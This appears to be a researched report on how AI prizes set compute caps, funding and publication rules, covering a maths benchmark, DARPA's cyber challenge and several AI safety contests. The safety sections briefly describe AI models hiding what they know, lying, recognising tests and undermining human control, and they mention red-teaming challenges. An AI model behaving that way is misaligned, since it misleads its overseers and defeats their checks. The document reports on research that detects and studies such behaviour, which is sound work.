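First Proof's next round, in October 2026, included an open-weight model for the first time. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their base models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), whose own system later attempted the same problems, reports the number of correct answers and the use of web search.

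| System | Base model | Web search | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic team) | Several closed models, including GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean (academic team) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | No | 0 |

When it announced the results, First Proof (2026) called the gap much wider than the lag of about four months that the research group Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks in May. The reviewers judged that the system based on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

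However, a single entry's score of zero is not enough to measure the lag. Humanize had no web search, unlike the three highest-scoring systems. A harness can also hold a model back. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, while Astra solved seven with a simple prompt, so Kimi K3 might have done better with a different harness. But all of Humanize's answers contained major errors, so web search and a better harness probably would not have closed the whole gap.

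On other tests, the same model was much closer to its closed rivals. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.59 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% at about ten times the cost. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 IMO problems to Kimi K3 and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math. All four got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). His test was unofficial, but it suggests that Olympiad problems no longer separate the best open-weight models from the best closed ones, although research problems still do.

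A contest entrant usually cannot run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If it used as much memory per parameter as gpt-oss-120b did in Nitarach's entry, holding the model would take about 1,800 GB, or 23 H100s, and AIMO gave each entry only one H100.

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores for smaller models, closer to what an entrant can use. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Kimi K3 scores 157.4, Qwen3.8-27B scores 149.4 and gpt-oss-120b scores 139.9. But they solved 28, 28 and 27 of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. A model that fits on one GPU can therefore be almost as good as one about a hundred times its size for a prize based on school-level mathematics, but an entrant limited to such models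 would start much further behind if the prize were based on research mathematics.

The hardware limit may also prevent a model that is good enough for AIMO's $5 million grand prize from winning it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that worked without internet access or outside tools at the 2026 IMO. The system used a great deal of computing while solving the problems. XTX Markets will pay the grand prize only for a gold-level performance in an AIMO-approved competition, so success at the IMO does not automatically count. If an approved competition had the same limits as Progress Prize 3, NVIDIA would have to make its system use far less computing.

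In an offline contest, the lag behind closed models does not affect an outsider's ranking much, because every rival has to work with published models too. A company that trains its own models could gain an advantage by entering one it had not yet released. NVIDIA's published models have not given it such an advantage so far. In Nitarach's tests, Nemotron-Super-120B scored only 23, although it made three attempts at each problem instead of eight. The greater risk for outsiders is that they depend on a handful of companies, any of which could stop publishing its best models or make them too large for a contest machine.

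When the rules allow closed models, outsiders can compete at the highest level if they can pay. ProofCouncil's academic team beat OpenAI's entry in October, partly by using OpenAI's model. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. Using an open-weight model does not remove that barrier, since Humanize used one and its run still cost about $2,000. First Proof plans to test open-weight and frontier systems separately in January 2027. This would give teams like Humanize more comparable rivals, but it would not lower their costs.

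## What do free cloud credits and stage funding change?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge lowered entrants' costs. It gave them free computing and paid $21 million of its $29.5 million in prizes before the final, so finalists did not have to finance two years of work in the hope of winning.

The entrants' automated systems earned points for demonstrating a flaw in open-source software, repairing it, judging whether a warning was correct, or matching these findings to one another. Repairs earned more points than demonstrations, and speed and accuracy raised scores.

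### How the money reached the teams

DARPA first planned to support some teams through Small Business Innovation Research, a US programme that funds research at small companies. In December 2023, DARPA (2023) replaced this plan with a Small Business Track, which offered $1 million each to up to seven American small businesses. Applicants submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages, which government experts scored. Applicants did not need a working system. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) assigned 35% of the score to evidence that the idea was feasible, 35% to the technical approach and 10% to the plan for releasing the system.

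This money worked more like a grant, although DARPA called it a prize. Experts chose promising proposals, and the winners were paid before they had results. They could keep the money without publishing anything, because the release rule applied only to teams that got past the semifinal. DARPA (2024) announced seven winners on 11 March 2024.

Other teams could enter the Open Track, which paid nothing in advance. Both tracks had the same scoring and equal access to donated computing. The contest formally began on 29 March, and teams had until 15 July to submit their systems. For this stage, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided each team with $5,000 in model credits, according to DARPA, and Microsoft added credits for Azure, its cloud service.

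The semifinal in August cut the field from 42 teams to seven. A system could spend four hours and $100 of model calls on each challenge, as Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes. DARPA (2024) awarded each of the seven finalists $2 million, and support then became much more generous:

| Stage | Cash | Free computing per team |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Track, March 2024 | $1 million to each of seven companies | None |
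| Semifinal, August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven finalists | $5,000 in model credits, plus Azure credits |
| Development for the final | None | $100,000 for Azure, and $50,000 in model credits from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| First practice round, April 2025 | None | $20,000 for Azure and $10,000 for model calls |
| Scored final, summer 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $85,000 for Azure and $50,000 for model calls |
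| Putting the systems to use | $200,000 offered to each finalist | None |

If the laboratories' donations were separate from the model budget for the final, each finalist had $385,000 of free computing, besides what it received for practice rounds. The $100,000 for development is unusual. ARC Prize supplies only the machine that scores an entry, while DARPA also paid for some of the work beforehand. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) excluded anything a system submitted after exceeding either scored budget.

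DARPA allowed each system $135,000 in the scored final, 2,700 times the $50 or so allowed for one ARC Prize run. That was about $2,500 for each of the final's 53 challenges, compared with 21 cents for each ARC Prize puzzle. The totals were closer because DARPA ran only seven systems, once each, on large clusters, while ARC Prize ran thousands of entries on small machines. DARPA could have spent at most $945,000, compared with about $760,000 for all of ARC Prize's entries in 2025.

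### Who reached the final

DARPA confirms the top three places and their prizes. The last column below shows each team's total awards from all stages, excluding the $200,000 for putting its system to use.

| Place | Team | Organisation behind it | $1 million in advance | Total prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung Research | No | $6 million |
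| 2nd | Trail of Bits | Small security company in New York | Yes | $6 million |
| 3rd | Theori | Security company with staff in the US and South Korea | No | $3.5 million |
| 4th | Fuzzing Brain | University researchers | No | $2 million |
| 5th | Shellphish | University researchers, registered through the Shellphish Support Syndicate | Yes | $3 million |
| 6th | 42-b3yond-6ug | University researchers, registered through Net Shield LLC | Yes | $3 million |
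| 7th | Lacrosse | Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company | Yes | $3 million |

Most of the finalists were outsiders, though Team Atlanta was a clear exception because of its connection to Samsung. Two of the finalists funded through the Small Business Track were groups of academics who had registered through a company.

Stage funding made teams' total winnings depend less on the final ranking. Trail of Bits came second but received as much in total as the winner, Team Atlanta. Lacrosse scored 9.6 points in the final and received $1 million more than Fuzzing Brain, which scored 153.7. DARPA also paid $3 million to three small businesses that never reached the final. A sponsor that pays early has to accept some mismatch between funding and results, because it cannot know which teams will succeed.

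It is hard to say how much the advance money helped. Four of the seven finalists were on DARPA's list of funded companies, while only three of the other 35 semifinalists reached the final. But the panel had chosen companies that could already show evidence for their ideas, and such companies were more likely to succeed anyway. In the final, the four funded teams averaged about 117 points and the other three about 252. The winner was not among the funded teams, but it included Samsung and several universities, so it may not have qualified as a small business.

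### The laboratories as suppliers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final. Microsoft provided expert advice, and the organisers paid for Azure in the scored rounds. A company that had signed a research agreement with DARPA to support the contest could not enter it or sponsor a team, and its employees could not compete as part of their jobs.

This kept the strongest model makers out of the ranking, but contestants could still use their models. Every finalist used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and most also used Google's. About 69% of the money spent on model calls in the final went to Anthropic and 25% to OpenAI. A team from one of the laboratories would probably have used only its employer's models, and might have had access to a model that nobody else could buy.

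Barring the suppliers from competing also made it easier to allow closed models, which could leak hidden problems to the companies that run them. The suppliers had no entry of their own to improve with leaked problems, and the final ran only once. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, explains that the organisers cut off internet access during the rounds, except to approved models and the resources needed to build the systems.

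The laboratories did not have to publish anything either. DARPA's release rule exempts outside commercial products and any intellectual property a team owned before the contest. A company unwilling to publish its best model for a prize could therefore help entrants use it. But anyone who downloads a finalist's system still has to buy access to the closed models, as with Poetiq's harness.

Free credits also influenced which models the teams used. According to *SoK*, two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, but only one used its fine-tuned model in the final. The others had little reason to fine-tune, which takes time, needs data and may not work, when they could use stronger closed models for free. DARPA let teams enter their own models if they published the parameters and showed the organisers how to recreate the training. *SoK* suggests a separate track for open models, which open-source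 developers could modify and run more cheaply.

The laboratories did not compete, so the results do not show how well one of them would have done. The closest comparison is an experiment in *SoK*, in which researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, a demonstration of each of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code correctly repaired 33, for about $120 in model calls. The finalists together repaired 43, but they had to find the flaws first. They also had to manage dozens of challenges at once, and many of them failed at this.

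### Did spending buy points?

No finalist used up either of its budgets. Together they spent about $355,000 of the available $945,000, according to figures in *SoK*:

| Team | Score | Cloud machines | Model calls | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 77% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 29% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 24% |
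| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 56% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 43% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | $7,700 | 6% |

Total spending is a poor guide to the ranking. The winner spent the most and the last-placed team, Lacrosse, spent the least, but Fuzzing Brain spent more than twice as much as Theori and scored 57 points fewer. The rank correlation between total spending and score is 0.46, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Without Lacrosse, the correlation falls to 0.14.

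Spending on model calls tracked the score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Only Theori and Fuzzing Brain are out of order. Trail of Bits (2025) concluded that "LLMs are money well-spent", which is plausible because all the teams used language models to write repairs, and repairs earned a large share of the points.

A crashed system stops both spending and scoring. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well at first, then almost stopped earning points, probably because one very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish reported that it had set its model budget incorrectly, which may explain why it used only 6% of the $50,000. Such failures would produce a correlation between model spending and score even if additional model calls did not improve scores.

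*SoK* attributes most of the gap between the teams to stability. Its authors include people from Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain, Lacrosse and the company that ran the contest, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the research, so they had an interest in how readers see the results. They also had incomplete logs, and they describe their explanations for individual crashes as hypotheses. Still, the teams' own accounts support the general point. Team Atlanta called balancing innovation with stability its greatest challenge, and 42-b3yond-6ug found that it had lost most of its points for repairs because of a fault in how it submitted them.

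Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of its strategy. Its score before penalties was about 227, compared with 220 for Trail of Bits, but it submitted many incorrect repairs and lost 16 points for inaccuracy. Dropping to third place cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money, nearly 50 times what it had spent on computing for its system.

### What the final achieved, and at what cost

In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws, or 86% of the total, up from 37% in the semifinal. They repaired 68%, up from 25%. Each finalist had received $2 million and a year to improve its system between the rounds. The results don't isolate the effect of this funding, because commercial models had also improved, computing budgets were much larger, and the organisers had changed the rules. In the semifinal, for example, a team had to demonstrate a flaw before it could earn points for a repair,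 which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 real, unplanted flaws, with repairs for 11 of them. *SoK* lists a later count of 25, with repairs for 12.

DARPA gave the average cost per competition task as about $152. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a demonstration of a flaw, a repair, a correct judgement of a warning or a correct match between findings, so it is not the cost of a repaired flaw. The same slides give total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Yet excluding duplicates, the teams made only 590 scored submissions, including incorrect ones. The organisers may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw.

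Spending per accepted repair is a more useful figure. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 for each of its 19 accepted repairs, and Team Atlanta about $3,300 for each of its 31. These sums cover finding the flaws, but not building the system or having a person check the repairs. That check is necessary because even the top two teams got roughly a fifth of their submitted repairs wrong.

### Releasing the systems and putting them to use

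DARPA required open release to speed up the technology's distribution and use, and it wanted owners of critical infrastructure to benefit without extra cost, according to Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025). Finalists had two weeks after the final to release both their semifinal and final systems. If a team didn't release a system, DARPA could publish it.

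The timing of the payments probably made this rule easier to accept. A team agreed to publish when it took the $2 million semifinal prize, so it could compare a guaranteed payment with the value of its secrets. If those secrets were worth $1.5 million, it would gain by agreeing even if it expected to finish last. An ARC Prize entrant makes a similar decision for a much smaller sum that it may never receive. The 35 teams that lost in the semifinal could keep their systems private, so DARPA gave up their ideas in exchange for a firm commitment to publish from the best seven.

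Four finalists released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three followed. Trail of Bits invited people to download its system, Buttercup, and run it on a laptop. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered each finalist another $200,000 (the $1.4 million mentioned earlier) to integrate its system into critical software. CyberScoop reports that to receive this money, teams had to show that their technology was in use. Representatives of the top three said they would put most of their winnings into further research and development or look for ways to sell the technology.

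By 2026, adoption still faced practical obstacles. The finalists had designed their systems for large Azure clusters, but *SoK* notes that a small group of volunteers is likely to have only a single cheap machine. Projects also need a way to pay for model calls and a process for handling automatically written repairs. Researchers at Georgia Tech have started OSS-CRS, an open-source project that aims to make such systems easier to combine and use. They have run two of Team Atlanta's components in it for the experiments in *SoK*, so the components have been reused, but by people closely connected to the winning team.

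The organisers have also been reporting the real flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, with guidance on fixing them. This helps even if no one installs a finalist's system.

### Which costs did the credits leave?

OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, said the $1 million awards would help give teams "equitable access to the resources required". The later stages came close to providing that access for computing. In the contest model, credits help an outsider by lowering the cost of effort, but the finalists left more than 60% of their final budgets unspent, so computing no longer held most of them back.

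Staff cost much more than computing. DARPA describes the core of the Trail of Bits team as ten engineers with deep experience of building security tools. If each engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, the ten cost $2 million, about five times the value of the free computing that a finalist received. Unlike model credits, the semifinal award could pay salaries, and on these assumptions it would have covered the team for the year before the final. The cash was therefore probably worth more than the credits to an outsider with people to pay.

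Most teams had to build their first system without that cash. An Open Track team needed people who could work on it for months before the semifinal with only a few thousand dollars in credits. Judging by the results, its chance of reaching the final was about one in twelve. Nobody knows how many potential entrants decided not to register because of these conditions. Teams also received the least development compute at this stage, when unknown teams most needed to prove themselves.

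Expertise was even harder to provide. Members of Theori had won the DEF CON hacking contest finals eight times, and members of Lacrosse had published work on a similar automated system in 2016. Lacrosse's result shows that experience did not guarantee success, but no finalist appears to have come from outside computer security or software research. The credits helped specialists with little money more than they helped newcomers to the field.

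DARPA's contest also required every team to include at least one US citizen or permanent resident, and its Small Business Track accepted only companies based in the United States. Nguyen and Trinh, who used ARC Prize's free machines from Hanoi, could not have entered without such a teammate, even with free credits.

Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams in the final, is the best evidence that a small team could overcome some of these costs. It had no advance award but came fourth, ahead of two larger university teams that had advance funding. AI tools wrote more than 90% of its code. Although it had the semifinal money and a year of support by then, its result suggests that model credits can replace some staff time as well as pay for the scored run.

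DARPA also paid for three practice rounds before the final so teams could find faults that appear only when a system runs at full scale. Trail of Bits had the best system in the first round by its own account, then "crashed hard" in the second. A team without free cloud machines might have discovered such a fault only in the final, when teams could no longer log in to fix their systems.

The large budgets created some of this difficulty. DARPA's finalists had to run many machines for 143 hours without touching them, which favoured teams with experience of large, reliable systems. An ARC Prize entrant receives one fixed machine and has no cluster to manage. *SoK* proposes that future contests add a track with limited resources, closer to what small software projects can afford. Entrants might achieve a fair amount in such a track. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that, in that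 first practice round, the company's system found and repaired a flaw in both challenges while spending only about $1,000 of its $30,000.

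## What entry rules have AI safety prizes used?

Safety prizes have been far smaller than the AI Cyber Challenge, and many have required work that software cannot easily score, such as a research proposal or a description of a model's weakness. A compute cap matters little in such contests. But in 2026, two safety contests adopted much of ARC Prize's format, including hidden tests, compute limits and a requirement to publish.

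### Prizes for written ideas

The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, paid for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted several such prizes, its four rounds attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and 17 people won. The organisers cited two problems, a lack of prestige and the time they spent running the prize. Automatic scoring would have reduced that time, because software can mark a thousand entries almost as easily as ten.

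The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected with ARC Prize, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI system to answer a straightforward question honestly when it knows the answer. This is hard when people cannot check the answer. For example, an AI system might predict that someone will tamper with a security camera so that the picture still looks normal. Trainers who see only the picture could not tell whether the system was reporting what it knew.

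The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to describe a training method in writing. The organisers then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method would produce dishonest answers. A proposal earned $5,000 if it dealt with every counterexample they had already published, even if they could defeat it with a new one. They offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea they had not considered. Entrants did not have to run experiments, so the contest had no compute cap and supplied no models or credits.

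ELK entrants allowed the organisers to publish their ideas with credit. If several proposals were similar, the organisers could post the shared idea with a counterexample, which every later proposal also had to address. Later entrants therefore faced a harder test, but they could avoid a method that had already failed. Entrants mostly saw why an idea didn't work, so they had less reason to converge on one approach than contestants in the TopCoder experiment on sharing, who saw working programs and copied them.

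The organisers also answered questions and commented on rough outlines. They were willing to pay for some ideas they already knew, because they wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to work on it. So the contest was partly a way to train and find researchers.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000, but more than a quarter of the proposals won money. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people entered the first round and eight of them won. An outsider with a good idea and no computing budget had a much better chance of winning money in this contest than in ARC Prize.

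### Prizes for tests and for weaknesses

SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, awarded prizes for new benchmarks that measure risks from AI or help reduce them. The organisers argued that researchers tend to improve whatever they can measure, so the field needs good measures of safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won smaller awards. If those five split the rest of the money equally, each received $20,000.

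OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge on Kaggle asked people to look for weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. Entrants could download the model, so OpenAI did not have to decide whom to let in. Durner, who took part, reports more than 600 submissions. Fifteen teams from among the prize-winners and honourable mentions later presented their findings. Employees of frontier laboratories helped organise and judge the contest.

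ARC Prize requires publication, but a safety prize can forbid it because other people could use a published weakness to cause serious harm. OpenAI's bounties for getting past its biology safeguards, for example, have admitted only approved participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements.

### A contest to detect AI lies

*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), from the research group Cadenza Labs, announced a $50,000 contest to build programs that detect when a language model is lying. (It is unrelated to Google's mathematics system Aletheia.) Cadenza Labs ran the contest in July with Schmidt Sciences and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that hosts large open-weight models for researchers. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. The organisers inferred a model's beliefs from the answers it gave consistently, including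 when nothing pushed it to lie.

Teams had to apply, and the organisers rated them on their members and their technical approach. The announcement gives no reason for this screening. Hosting models for contestants is expensive, so the organisers may have wanted to save the machines for teams likely to use them. An accepted team did not need its own GPU and could examine the internals of models too large for most outsiders to run. But a newcomer with no research record needed the organisers' approval to enter, which ARC Prize does not require.

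One team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the scoring conditions in its *aletheia retrospective* (2026). A detector had 30 minutes for each set of 400 conversations, or 4.5 seconds per conversation, and no internet access. EleutherAI says the time limit was meant to ensure that the methods could work at scale.

The contest had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, send the suspect model further questions and use a weaker model as a judge. The only permitted judge was a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, while the suspects had between 27 and 120 billion. The white-box track also gave detectors access to the suspect's internal calculations.

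The limit on the judge seems to have had a large effect on scores. In the first week, a team called yy scored 0.90 on the black-box track, where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1, and EleutherAI scored 0.71. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. After a month of work with the permitted judge, EleutherAI's black-box method had reached only 0.83. The two methods may have differed in other ways, but better base models had a similar effect in the mathematics prize.

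EleutherAI led for most of the month, until a team called SAIN Groningen overtook it on both tracks on the last day. By then the organisers had switched to a different measure, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement:

| Team | Black-box track | White-box track |
|---|---|---|
| SAIN Groningen | About 0.95 | About 0.97 |
| EleutherAI | 0.926 | 0.945 |

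These scores come from the public leaderboard. The final ranking depends on unseen data, and the organisers had not announced it when EleutherAI published its account.

Access to the models' internals raised both teams' scores by only about 0.02. Many of the lies were false statements of fact, such as a wrong atomic number, which a second model could check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI's internal detectors worked well on some kinds of lie and did worse than chance on others. The white-box rule might be more valuable in a contest about lies that nobody can check against known facts, but such lies are harder for organisers to label.

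Every entrant, not just the winners, had to agree to have their code published under the permissive MIT licence. Thirty teams signed up. Despite weekly prizes, only three submitted a detector in the first week, and 19 had done so by the end. Nobody has established whether the licence discouraged the other 11 or whether they ran out of time.

The requirement to publish did little to help teams learn from one another during the contest. EleutherAI complains that the teams worked in isolation and says it learned more from a short conversation with SAIN Groningen afterwards than from the previous two weeks of research. It suggests splitting the contest into rounds of about two weeks and revealing the winning methods after each one. ARC Prize's milestone prizes do something similar over several months.

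### A cap that counts calculations

The Alignment Research Center's second contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, has a more precise compute cap than ARC Prize. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the long-term aim is to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system many times may never produce the rare behaviour, and a very intelligent system might recognise a test, so the organisers want methods that predict behaviour from a model's parameters.

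The organisers have begun with a much simpler problem, small networks with random parameters. These networks have not learned anything, so they cannot deceive anyone. The organisers hope that methods for random networks can later be adapted to trained ones, but this is unproven.

AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, sets out the task. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own table of parameters, W, and replaces negative results with zero:

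output of layer ℓ = max(0, W_ℓ × output of layer ℓ − 1)

The first layer receives random inputs, and an entry must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The obvious method, called sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Entrants try to get a more accurate estimate than sampling does with the same number of calculations.

The cap limits floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives a limit of about 2.2 trillion operations for each network. That is enough to run the network on 65,536 random inputs if each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition. A computer that does 100 billion operations a second would reach the limit in 22 seconds, so outsiders can easily test their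 entries.

The organisers of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge count operations so that contestants will concentrate on algorithms. Faster code or a faster processor does not give them any extra operations, whereas in ARC Prize, Nguyen and Trinh gained points by fitting more work onto four GPUs in 12 hours. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) specifies an ordinary scoring machine with 16 virtual processors, no GPU and no network connection.

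An entry that spends less than the budget gets a discount on its error. If it uses C operations out of a budget of B, its score is

average squared error × max(0.5, C / B)

and a lower score is better. With sampling, doubling the number of inputs halves the expected squared error but also doubles C, so the score stays the same anywhere between half the budget and all of it. To improve the score, a team has to get more accuracy out of each operation. Below half the budget the discount stops growing, which prevents a very cheap but inaccurate program from winning.

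Counting operations creates work for the organisers. In the first phase, which closed on 31 July, entrants could use outside software, and AIcrowd converted that software's running time into operations at an unfavourable rate. In the second phase, entrants must do all calculation through the organisers' own counting software, because a fair comparison requires counting everyone's operations the same way. Teams that had relied on other software had to rewrite their programs. Automated checks look for violations, and people review the cases the checks cannot settle.

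According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), a participant pointed out that the software counts operations on tables made up mostly of zeros in full, although some real hardware can process such tables with less computation. The count for a method built on these tables therefore includes arithmetic that the method could have skipped. The Alignment Research Center said a change was worth considering but did not promise one.

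### What the operation count leaves out

As in ARC Prize, the cap does not cover development compute. Entrants may upload parameters and tables prepared earlier, and AIcrowd says it cannot track the compute used to produce them. The final ranking uses newly generated networks, so entrants cannot memorise the answers. But a team with many machines could still train a predictor on a huge number of random networks and upload the result.

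The organisers discourage this through a judged prize. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $120,000 for the best scores over the two main phases and $30,000 for the best algorithmic contributions. In the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the organisers say they are less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned numbers, and prefer an approach that explains how a network's structure produces its average output. Entrants may use language models as much as they like, but they must disclose this and label any explanation they have not checked.

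A fifth of the money is a fairly weak incentive, and the best programs in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers responded by making the networks four times as wide and half as deep for the second phase, which helps methods that calculate how averages and other statistics change from one layer to the next. AIcrowd openly gives this as the reason for the change. A sponsor can thus favour the kind of idea it wants without banning the alternatives, but winning on a test chosen this way is weaker evidence that a method is better in general.

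A team must release its code under a recognised open-source licence to collect a prize. Otherwise, the money goes to the next eligible team. The town hall summary does not explain this rule. Teams competing for the contribution prize must also write up their method, but may email the write-up privately. Public write-ups can earn an additional community prize, typically $500 to $5,000.

So far, most of the strong programs remain unexplained. A participant's review, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who looked at 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that did better than their own, nearly all undocumented. The review concludes that prizes for scores reward teams for keeping quiet, while prizes for contributions reward them for publishing. Those submissions may come from far fewer teams, since each team could submit 50 a day. The winners will still have to release their code,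 but a team that finishes just outside the prizes will not, even if its method is new.

The second phase closes on 17 October 2026. As of early October, AIcrowd does not appear to have announced any winners of the first phase. People in most countries can win money. AIcrowd told a participant in Ukraine that eligibility depends on where winners live, not their citizenship, and that people living in areas under comprehensive sanctions are not eligible.

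### Paying before there is a result

Aletheia's Quest needed recordings of models lying before anyone could compete to detect the lies. Cadenza Labs' request for proposals, *Red Team*, offered each selected team $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing to build a dataset, with a possible further $15,000 for meeting an agreed specification. Nine teams built datasets. If all of them received the maximum, the organisers spent $243,000 on the test, almost five times the prize pool. ARC Prize also has to pay for good hidden problems, but it is easier to be sure that a puzzle has a correct answer than to establish what a model believes.

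The UK government's AI Security Institute goes further in paying for work in advance through its Alignment Project, which is a grant programme, not a prize. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that successful applicants may receive cash for salaries and research expenses, cloud computing credits, and help from expert researchers. The institute decides the amounts case by case.

These grants can cover costs that most safety prizes leave to entrants, much as DARPA's advance awards to small businesses did. But applicants have to convince experts before they can show that an idea works, so someone with an unusual idea and no reputation may do better in an open contest.

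### How the rules compare

The table compares the Alignment Research Center's two contests with Aletheia's Quest:

| | ELK proposals (2022) | Aletheia's Quest (2026) | White-Box Estimation Challenge (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants submit | A written training method | A lie detector | A program that estimates a network's average outputs |
| Prize money | $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal | $50,000 in total | At least $150,000 in total |
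| Evaluation compute | None needed | 30 minutes per 400 conversations | A fixed number of operations per network |
| Development compute | None needed | Hosted models, according to need | No limit, at the entrant's expense |
| Models studied | None | Open-weight models, hosted by the organisers | Random networks, generated by the organisers |
| Who can enter | Anyone with a proposal | Teams that pass a screening | Anyone who accepts the rules |
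| What becomes public | Any proposal the organisers choose to post | Every entry | Prize-winners' code |
| Entries | 197 proposals | Detectors from 19 teams | At least 1,405 scored submissions in the first phase |
| Result | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | SAIN Groningen led before the final test | No winners announced by early October |

The two contests that automatically score programs both cap evaluation compute, but for different reasons. Cadenza Labs and its partners wanted detectors that people could afford to run on many conversations, and a limit on running time suits that purpose. The Alignment Research Center has little practical use for a fast estimate of what a random network does. It wanted to compare algorithms, which a count of operations suits better.

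The organisers of both 2026 contests require open release but say little about why. Entrants probably give up less by publishing than would a start-up with a secret method for solving ARC Prize's puzzles, because few companies can sell a way of estimating the outputs of random networks. A good lie detector might have more commercial value, and Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection contest, has the stricter publication rule.

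The known winners and leaders are mostly individuals and small research groups, which is unsurprising when the largest single prize is $50,000. NVIDIA entered the mathematics prize partly because the work was useful for its products. A company that sells AI systems might have a similar reason to build a lie detector.

None of the three contests gave entrants access to the internals of a closed frontier model. The largest model in Aletheia's Quest had 120 billion parameters, and the networks in the second phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge have about 17 million. Outsiders can study such models without a lab's permission, but these contests alone don't show whether their methods would work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

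## Which rules carry over from capability prizes to safety prizes?

The case for each rule changes with safety prizes, because a safety method has to work on the systems that worry people. A few companies own most of those systems, and the method does little good until they adopt it. A capability prize can succeed even if nobody ever uses the winning method on a frontier model.

### Compute caps

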